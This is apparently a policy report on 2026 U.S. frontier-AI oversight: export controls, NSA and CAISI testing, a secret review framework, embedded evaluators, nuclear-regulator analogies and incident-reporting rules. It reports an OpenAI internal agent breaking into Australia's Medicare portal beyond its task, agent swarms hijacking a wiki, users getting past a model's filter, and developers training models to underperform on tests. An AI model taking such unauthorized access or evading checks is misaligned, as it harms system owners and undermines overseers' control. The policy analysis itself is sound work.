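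A scale of remedies also wouldn't help much if the developer refuses the lowest one. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. If that account is accurate, officials needed the power to order a repair and used a license requirement instead.

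### Narrower measures for a model already in use

| Measure | Who loses something | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking nationality | Foreign users | A poor guide to intent |
| Blocking security requests | Programmers | Stops harmless work too |
| Access for named organizations | Everyone off the list | Favors large, well-connected users |
| Searching stored conversations | Users' privacy | Finds misuse only afterward |

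**Checking nationality**, the measure the order implied, was the least practical. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship. A Canadian in Seattle on a work visa is a foreign person, while an American in Toronto is not. A business customer would have to check every employee. Anthropic could have collected identity documents, as banks do, over several weeks but not in 90 minutes. A foreign intelligence service could also have used an American's account.

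**Blocking security requests** would probably have been the best temporary measure. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 everything that resembled security work until it had closed the gap in its filter. Most people who used Fable 5 for translation or legal drafting would have noticed no difference. Programmers would have had some ordinary debugging requests sent to the weaker model, because debugging is hard to distinguish from looking for a security flaw. The government might have refused to trust a broader filter just after someone had got past the existing one, but CAISI could have tested it, as it later tested the new classifier.

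**Limiting access to named organizations** was an option from the beginning, because Anthropic already restricted Mythos 5 that way. This suits a tool for specialists, but it would exclude nearly everyone from a general product. Small firms like Legion would also be less likely than large companies to get onto a government list.

**Searching stored conversations** would have shown whether anyone besides the researchers had used the technique, a question neither side seems to have discussed in public. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, and the model had been out for only three days, so the company should have had a record of nearly everything anyone had asked the model.

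All four measures depend on Anthropic running the model on computers it controls or supervises, so none would work on a model whose weights the developer has published.

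## Deciding who tests a model that is both a product and a security concern

Someone has to judge how dangerous a model is before a government can choose a suitable measure. A government needs its own testers if it does not want to rely on a competitor's report, as happened in June 2026. The United States has two obvious candidates.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects secret American ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian measurement agency. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence"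 with "super intelligence," according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*.

The NSA has classified information and specialists that a civilian agency lacks. A civilian agency can publish its findings, hear appeals from developers if Congress lets it, and study harms unrelated to national security.

### What each agency can test

The NSA can test a model on classified systems that few others may access. In a controlled exercise, Mythos Preview found flaws in nearly all the classified systems involved within hours, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Senator Mark Warner, who had learned of the result from the NSA's director, described it at a hearing. Officials stressed that the model found the flaws but did not exploit them. CAISI could not have run this exercise by itself. It would also struggle to judge how much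 a model adds to what foreign spies can already do, because that depends on secret intelligence.

But much serious security testing can be done without secret information. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a new Chinese model. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Another test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

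The two institutes also published the weaknesses of their test. The simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. Because the results were not classified, a bank's security staff could read all this and decide how worried to be.

| Question about a model | Better placed to answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
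| Can it break into classified networks? | NSA | Few others may run the test |
| Does it give foreign spies anything new? | NSA | The answer depends on secret intelligence |
| Can it attack ordinary software? | Either | Good public tests exist |
| Can users get past its filters? | Either | CAISI has already tested Anthropic's |
| Does it mislead patients or help swindlers? | CAISI | These harms fall outside the NSA's work |

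### What the June executive order set up

Trump gave most of the responsibility for testing to security agencies in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave 60 days to design a testing system to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

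The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models have crossed that threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

The order also required a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days, then work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, and the order sets no timetable for the later stage, so the public may wait considerably longer.

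Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a new model. Another clause, near the end of the order, denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer cannot sue under it if the government takes 60 days instead of 30.

Section 3 does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the system. For the decision on an individual model, Trump named four parties for the NSA's director to consult, none of them from Commerce: the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and other Pentagon officials as appropriate. Yet NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government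 for testing commercial systems.

The order's benchmarks cover only hacking. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects comments from a policy institute that broadly welcomed the order. In it, Theo Bearman argues that the threshold should also consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks and a model's ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never release, and the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in supports this view.

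### The framework the White House kept private

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. Trump had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself, so many people expected to read it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said unclassified material was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone.

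On August 4, officials went through the text with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework from people who attended briefings, and Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), have "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employee access. Several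 officials from different agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares smaller developers paperwork, although Nolan found that some of them worried customers would prefer a model that appeared to have the government's approval. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights and testing before release therefore matters most for open models.

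Asking for nearly finished models creates a similar gap, because the developer's own staff may have used a model for months before its review begins. If Axios is right about the limits on employees, the review would interrupt that use for up to 30 days but would not examine the earlier use.

It is unclear how much anyone has used the framework. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not name the companies taking part or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The text was still private on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. Companies had shown models to the government before the framework existed, as Google did with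 its 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, so early government access to a new model would not prove the framework was working.

### What happened to the civilian tester

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, which Gizmodo summarizes in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some in the administration thought Trump had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

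Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its research where possible. He pointed out that American businesses had learned of security flaws in DeepSeek's models from CAISI's public reports.

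The Associated Press report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was too broad. The center released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8 and the Kimi K3 results two weeks later, and NIST's list of the center's publications also includes a later report on GLM-5.3 and new guides to testing practice. But the list shows no report on an American model since June. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives only averages for American models and does not name them.

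Nobody seems to have planned the resulting division of labor. A civilian agency publishes tests of Chinese open models, while a group led by security agencies tests American closed models in private. An American hospital can now learn more from its government about Kimi K3's hacking capabilities than about those of the American model it is more likely to buy.

CAISI also lost some of its independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In the spring, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the center. By October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to an article in The Information cited by Reuters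 (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November, PBS News reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026).

Closer contact might get CAISI's findings to decision-makers faster. But a civilian tester has little independence if the officials who negotiate with AI companies also supervise its staff and decide what it may publish.

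### When the tester is also a customer

The Pentagon openly uses GenAI.mil and classified networks to run the kind of models that the NSA's director has to judge. The NSA is more secretive, so the evidence about its own use needs to be interpreted more carefully.

Kosiba said on the record at a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that "access" could mean an ordinary subscription, a copy on a government network or a model to test. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) first reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. According to Defense One, current and former officials later told the *New York Times* that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and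 Iranian ones. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the June shutdown.

Together with Warner's testimony, this is good evidence that the NSA uses at least one of the models it would have to assess. There is much less evidence that it has used one to attack anyone. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes the use as offensive, but looking for weaknesses in a foreign network stops short of breaking into it.

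In a memorandum issued within days of the order, the president also directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), which connects this provision with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

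The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and licensed the nuclear industry. The NSA does not promote AI companies, but it wants to use their products, which could bias its judgment in either direction. It has a reason to delay others' access to a model if it likes being among the first to use a powerful hacking tool, but it may be too lenient about the model's filters if it wants fewer refusals. The official who decides whether Anthropic's next model is a security concern also works in the department that is fighting Anthropic in court.

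Another problem is that if the NSA finds that a new model can break into a common program, it can keep the flaw for spying instead of warning the program's maker. The agency reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company. In 2017 someone leaked the NSA's exploit, and the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in British hospitals and in businesses around the world. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and repairing flaws, but the order doesn't require the NSA to hand over what it finds while testing a model.

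The arrangement is defensible because people who use a model every day learn things about it that a short test misses, and the NSA needs the models on its own networks to be safe. Its decision also has less legal force than an AEC license did, because a developer may ignore it. The AEC's conflict between promoting and judging a technology therefore returns in a weaker form, as a conflict between using and judging one. But outsiders have a harder time checking the NSA, which decides in secret, than they did the AEC, which held public hearings on reactor licenses.

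The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers for funding. Their review would help catch technical errors, but they work under contracts with the Pentagon, so they would still serve the same customer.

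### Voluntary cooperation or a license in disguise?

The administration has said little to defend its secrecy, but some of it is reasonable. A public list of hacking tests would show foreign governments which attacks worry the NSA most. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or stop just under the threshold. Voluntary cooperation has advantages too. Trump wrote in the order that he did not want "overly burdensome regulation" to stifle the industry. A framework that companies help to write can also start in two months, whereas Congress might take years. Companies may also reveal more about a model's faults to a partner than to an agency that can fine them.

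These arguments justify secret tests much better than a secret procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) draws a comparison with export rules, which for decades have had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A foreign spy would learn almost nothing from a review's deadline. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision not to publish "baffling."

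Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and cites the June shutdown and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as evidence. He warns that a president could use such a system to favor a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a new model before an election. Both cases are hypothetical, but nobody outside the process could rule them out. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, also sees a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's rules.

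The charge that the framework amounts to licensing is partly right. A licensing system requires permission before release and punishes a company that goes ahead without it. No law does that here, and the June order applied to models that were already on sale. A small developer, or one that publishes its weights, can apparently ignore the framework. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need government contracts and have seen how Commerce can use export controls, so they would find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release.

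For those companies the arrangement may be worse than a license, because a company that "agrees" to delay a model has no decision to challenge in court, while one that is denied a license does, usually with written or stated reasons. To fix this, De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, release by default when it ends, written reasons, and an appeal to a different authority. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model briefly, but wants disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress when that happens.

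The voluntary approach also has a weakness if the companies really are free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review will miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time allowed is too short.

### Testing agreements and evaluators inside companies

CAISI tests closed models under agreements with their developers. In the first agreements, signed in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older two, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

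The agreements can give testers access that ordinary customers don't have. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers ran closed American models with their safeguards switched off. But the 2024 agreements did not require anyone to publish results, and a company can deny CAISI this access by not signing.

Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

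OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which looks for deception and hidden goals in models; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

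| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led review | Up to 30 days before other partners | At the government's discretion | The tester is also a customer |
| CAISI's agreements | Before and after release | White House officials have restricted it | Depends on the company and the White House |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Independent, with narrow redactions | Anthropic can stop inviting it |
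| Four groups at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Independent, with redactions and possible delays | OpenAI agrees to the scope |

Evaluators inside a company can see what a 30-day review of a finished model would miss, such as how staff use a model before release and whether managers ignore a warning. They can also compare what a company tells the public with what its engineers tell each other. METR works at both companies, so it may notice when one is careless about something the other takes seriously.

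METR has less power than a bank examiner, though. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behavior, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end its access. Outside evaluators also lack the NSA's secrets, so they could not have run the exercise on classified systems. They can usefully check what companies tell the government, but they cannot replace a government tester.

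### Signs that an arrangement is failing

The clearest warning about the NSA-led review would be a pattern in its decisions. If companies on good terms with the Pentagon got quick reviews and Anthropic got slow ones for similar models, the reviewer would be acting as a customer instead of judging impartially. Reviews that regularly ran past 30 days without a written reason would suggest that the process was no longer voluntary in practice, as would a list of trusted partners that consisted mainly of the government's large contractors. Software makers could also watch whether reports of flaws reach them soon after the NSA receives a new model.

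Nobody can look for most of these patterns now because the government does not release the figures. De Mooy has proposed yearly statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, which would make the patterns possible to look for and would not reveal any test.

CAISI already shows several signs of trouble. It had no permanent director as of November, it has published no new report on an American model since June, and its staff answer informally to the White House. Another sign would be a gap between its private and public conclusions, such as a leaked assessment calling a model dangerous after the center had published only praise. Losing its agreement with a major developer would matter more than any of these, because CAISI cannot test a closed model properly without the company's help.

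Observers should watch how a company responds to an unwelcome report from embedded evaluators. A company that trusted the process would publish a reply and keep the evaluators in place, while one that did not might narrow the agreed scope, let the contract expire, or ask for a delay that lasted until customers had already adopted the model. Redactions should hide trade secrets and security details, but a report that also redacted the evaluators' conclusions would be close to worthless. A later serious incident involving an internal model that the evaluators had never seen would show that their access had been too narrow from the start.

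## Choosing which of the nuclear regulator's powers to copy

METR and the other evaluators working inside AI companies can publish what they find, but they cannot order a company to do anything. The NRC can refuse a license, inspect a plant, and fine an executive who knowingly hides a defect. Its licensing power dates from 1954, and Congress added the duty to report defects in 1974. Someone designing an AI regulator can copy these powers one at a time. A few relied on things that AI lacks, such as government-owned laboratories, but most would suit any dangerous industry.

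### Borrowing a procedure without claiming a likeness

Some of what Congress wrote about uranium may still be useful for AI, even though AI has no counterpart to uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that many use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow a concept, as in a proposal that adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which rival states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw a warning from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead.

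Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires closer similarity between nuclear work and AI, but what has to be similar depends on the policy. A rule that sorts material by enrichment can be copied only if something in AI behaves like uranium, while a duty to report defects requires only companies that can discover them, an agency to tell, and a workable definition of a defect. The works on domestic safety in Hatz's review also draw on aviation, medicines and finance, so procedures such as defect reporting were probably never unique to reactors.

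| Provision of the 1974 Act | Does it need a scarce material or state laboratories? | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mandate (2 and 201) | No | A body that judges models and does not build, buy or promote them |
| Five members with fixed terms (201) | No, but it needs courts that enforce limits on removal | Fixed terms without secure tenure |
| Authority over some government facilities (202) | It needs facilities that Congress can list | Authority over listed kinds of government AI |
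| Research office (205) | In practice it used state laboratories | A legal right to test companies' models |
| Duty to report defects (206) | No | Reports of dangerous behavior, including in unreleased models |
| Public reports of abnormal occurrences (208) | No | Short public notices of serious incidents |

### A separate mandate

When the U.S. Congress separated licensing from development, it also declared that each side should have adequate "technical and other resources." Section 305(b) added that the NRC's funding should reflect the growth of the nuclear power industry. Neither clause could bind later Congresses, which set the budget, but tying funding to industry growth suits AI. A testing body with a flat budget will fall behind if the models it tests cost ten times more to build every few years. The NRC now raises nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. This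 funding is steadier, but it gives those companies a reason to lobby for a smaller agency.

Section 209 lets the directors of the NRC's reactor, materials and research offices report directly to the commissioners, and the executive director may not stop them. In an AI agency, the head of testing could use the same right to bring an unwelcome result to the agency's leaders. That right would not have helped CAISI in June, because the order to stop publishing came from the White House.

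The main part of the NRC's mandate is licensing. Under its traditional procedure, a utility needed a permit to build a reactor and later a license to run it, so the regulator examined the design before construction began. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the NRC as one of three models for approving AI, along with the agencies that certify aircraft and drugs. It considers approval at three points: before training, before a developer releases the weights, and before it offers access over the internet. The paper borrows the requirement to build in protection against accidents from nuclear licensing. For AI, that could mean keeping a system off outside networks and making its weights harder to steal.

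Licensing of this kind does not depend on a special material, although it is easier to enforce when construction is slow and visible, as with a reactor. It requires a new law. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine to any agency that claims the power under an old statute. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a rule against releasing weights would be easier to defend in court than one against publishing research.

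### Five commissioners whom the president can dismiss

Section 201 gave the NRC five members, each with one vote and full access to the information needed for the job. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year. A president who dismisses nobody therefore normally cannot fill three seats until July of the third year in office. However, the president can replace the chair with another commissioner at any time.

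This structure did not by itself make the NRC a good regulator. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. That October, a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the NRC could not fulfill its responsibility for safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It found that some of the AEC's tendency to promote nuclear power had survived, and that the NRC focused too much on written rules for equipment and too little on the people running the plants.

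Most of the NRC's first employees had come from the AEC, so this was predictable. An AI regulator that hired its experts from OpenAI and Google would face a similar problem, and it has few other places to find them. Kemeny's commission also wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power in 1980. According to Wellock and Boyle, the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

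Political pressure on the agency increased in 2025. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May, President Trump told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. He also told it to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power along with safety, which brought back some of the promotional role that Congress had removed in 1974. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a reason.

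The 1974 Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Congress had used the same words in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the FTC provision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, and that officials who exercise such executive power must answer to the president. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's members.

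The decision concerned only the FTC, but lawyers expect it to affect other agencies. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* lists the NRC among the agencies that Congress structured similarly. Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the decision "almost certainly" invalidates the limits on removal at other independent agencies. All Rise News' *SCOTUS gave Trump more power than a king* adds that it seems to retroactively approve the 2025 dismissals, including the one at the NRC.

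Congress can still copy section 201 for AI, but the benefit would be much smaller. A president could dismiss the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. Three commissioners make a quorum at the NRC, and all three may come from one party. The agency would be as slow as a committee, but its members would lack the secure tenure that justified having one. A single administrator, which Kemeny's commission recommended, now looks like the simpler choice. The best remaining argument for five members is that a dissenter with full access to the evidence can at least object in public before being dismissed.

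The Supreme Court left some room for other designs. It did not decide whether the president may freely dismiss the heads of the Federal Reserve, and it acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power. An agency that can block a model surely exercises executive power. A separate body that only tests models and publishes the results would have a better claim to protecting its leaders from dismissal, though no court has ruled on such a body.

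Congress also has its own auditor, the Comptroller General, whom the president cannot dismiss. Section 306(b) required the Comptroller General to evaluate the NRC's licensing work within five years. An AI law could require such an audit every year, by staff cleared to read the classified part of the record.

### Research that depends on the developer

Section 205 gave the NRC a research office so that it could check the industry's claims. The Act calls this work "confirmatory assessment," meaning that developers do the original research and the regulator tests their findings. The office had no large laboratories of its own. ERDA and every other federal agency had to do research for the NRC at the NRC's expense, consult it on priorities, and give it information and physical access to their facilities.

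The NRC therefore paid the government's reactor developer to help test whether reactors were safe. At the Idaho laboratory, engineers deliberately let the cooling water escape from a small working reactor called LOFT, and the NRC used the results to check its computer models of such an accident. A second set of test reactors would have been expensive, so it made sense to share the developer's. But a laboratory that gets most of its money from a developer has some reason to avoid embarrassing it.

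Section 205 translates worst to AI because the government has no laboratory that trains frontier models. The people and equipment are inside the companies, and CAISI sees closed models only when a company agrees. An AI version of the section would require developers as well as agencies to cooperate. It would list what developers must provide, such as a version of the model without its filters, models still in internal use, and enough computing to run the tests. The regulator should choose the questions and keep the results. Testing at the company's own site would be cheaper than moving the weights to a government supercomputer, and would avoid making another copy that could be stolen.

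Section 205(e) also requires every other agency to give the NRC information, within the limits of existing law, and this duty is worth copying too. A similar clause could require the NSA to share what it learned from a classified test with a civilian AI regulator, as long as the regulator had cleared staff and a secure place to read the results.

### Government systems that a civilian regulator could examine

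Under section 202, the NRC's authority over ERDA's new demonstration reactors depended on how ERDA used them, for instance to supply a utility's grid.

An AI law could use a similar test. The regulator would have authority over a government system if it serves the public or runs the same model that a company sells. That would cover the version of Gemini on GenAI.mil but not a drone's purpose-built targeting software. The regulator would examine the model without reading what officers had asked it. The Pentagon would probably still resist, and Congress would have to specify who decides when the Pentagon and the regulator disagree about whether a system is covered.

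### Reporting defects and publishing incidents

Section 206 applies to directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, run or supply parts for a regulated nuclear facility. They must tell the NRC immediately if they obtain information "reasonably indicating" that the facility breaks a safety rule or contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard. They are excused if they know someone else has already informed the NRC. Anyone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report faces a civil penalty. The company must also post the rule prominently on its premises.

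Section 208 requires the NRC to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. These are unplanned events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. The Act required the reports every quarter, and Congress later made them annual. Within 15 days of learning of such an event, the NRC must also publish the event's date, place, nature and probable consequences as widely as reasonably possible. It can add the cause and the remedy once it knows them. Courts may review the NRC's decision about whether an event is an abnormal occurrence.

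Neither duty needs a scarce material or a state laboratory, but both need someone to study the reports. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Its manufacturer and the NRC both knew about the event, but neither gave operators of similar plants a clear warning. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to analyze operating experience across the industry. An AI regulator would need such an office from the start, because a trick that one company's agent has discovered may work for another's.

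OpenAI's record in 2026 is a good argument for a legal duty to report incidents. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI responded on September 5 by promising a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents," according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). By then its security team had documented another break-in that it had not yet reported to the victim.

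### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

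OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it internally by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office first heard of it nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported the prime minister's public complaint about OpenAI's delay on September 24.

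The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI had recorded the incident within 54 days, at least 29 days before the email. Different reporting rules would have affected only some of this delay.

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify at once | OpenAI's knowledge, August 12 | August 12 | Email on September 10 |
| Notify within 72 hours | OpenAI's knowledge, August 12 | August 15 | Email on September 10 |
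| Evaluate for up to 60 days, then notify | OpenAI's discovery, August 12 | After October 11 | Email on September 10 |
| Publish within 15 days, after prompt notice | Regulator's receipt, August 12 | August 27 | Public by September 24 |
| Publish within 15 days, after the actual email | Receipt, September 10 | September 25 | Public by September 24 |

A duty to notify at once would have saved at least four weeks, during which anyone else could have found the same flaw. The 15-day rule alone would have changed almost nothing, because the breach became public within 15 days of the email anyway. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days, because the company had not yet noticed the breach. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents while they run, or review the logs within a fixed number of days.

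The word "immediately" also needs a definition. The NRC's regulation under section 206, known as Part 21, gives companies up to 60 days to evaluate a possible defect. They then have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC. OpenAI's email would have arrived well within those limits. Sixty days may be reasonable for deciding whether a cracked pipe is dangerous, but a company can already see from an agent's logs that it has entered someone else's computer. For AI, the time limit should run from when anyone on the company's security staff confirms the intrusion, even if no director has read the file.

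A regulator could also have decided that the breach was too small to publish. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Section 208 covers only events that are significant for public health or safety, and the taking of a few program files might not meet that standard. An AI rule should cover any unauthorized entry by an agent into an outside system, whatever the agent took, because the same behavior could do much more damage next time. The rule could keep section 208's two stages, with a first notice that named the victim and described the harm, and technical details published only after the owner had repaired the flaw.

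Jurisdiction is harder to settle. Section 206 covers facilities that American law regulates, and the notice goes to the American regulator. A literal copy would have required OpenAI to notify Washington in August, but not Canberra. Australia can pass its own law, but would have to enforce it against a company based in California. The simplest remedy is to require the developer to notify both its home regulator and the owner of the affected system. The United States can order an American company to notify someone abroad without negotiating a treaty. Each government would also need an official address that someone monitors around the clock, since a public inbox and nine days of internal delay used up some of Australia's warning time.

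Australia has started on its own rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes 18 recommendations from a government review, all of which Albanese accepted on November 10. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted by Bot Mutiny is only to "consider" it. The review also raised a possible offense of failing to prevent AI incidents. The government has kept the review's findings private, even though the review examined slow disclosure. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), new AI laws are expected from 2027.

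### Three proposals in Congress and a separate agency

By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Rasser instead proposes that Congress create a security review agency with its own emergency powers.

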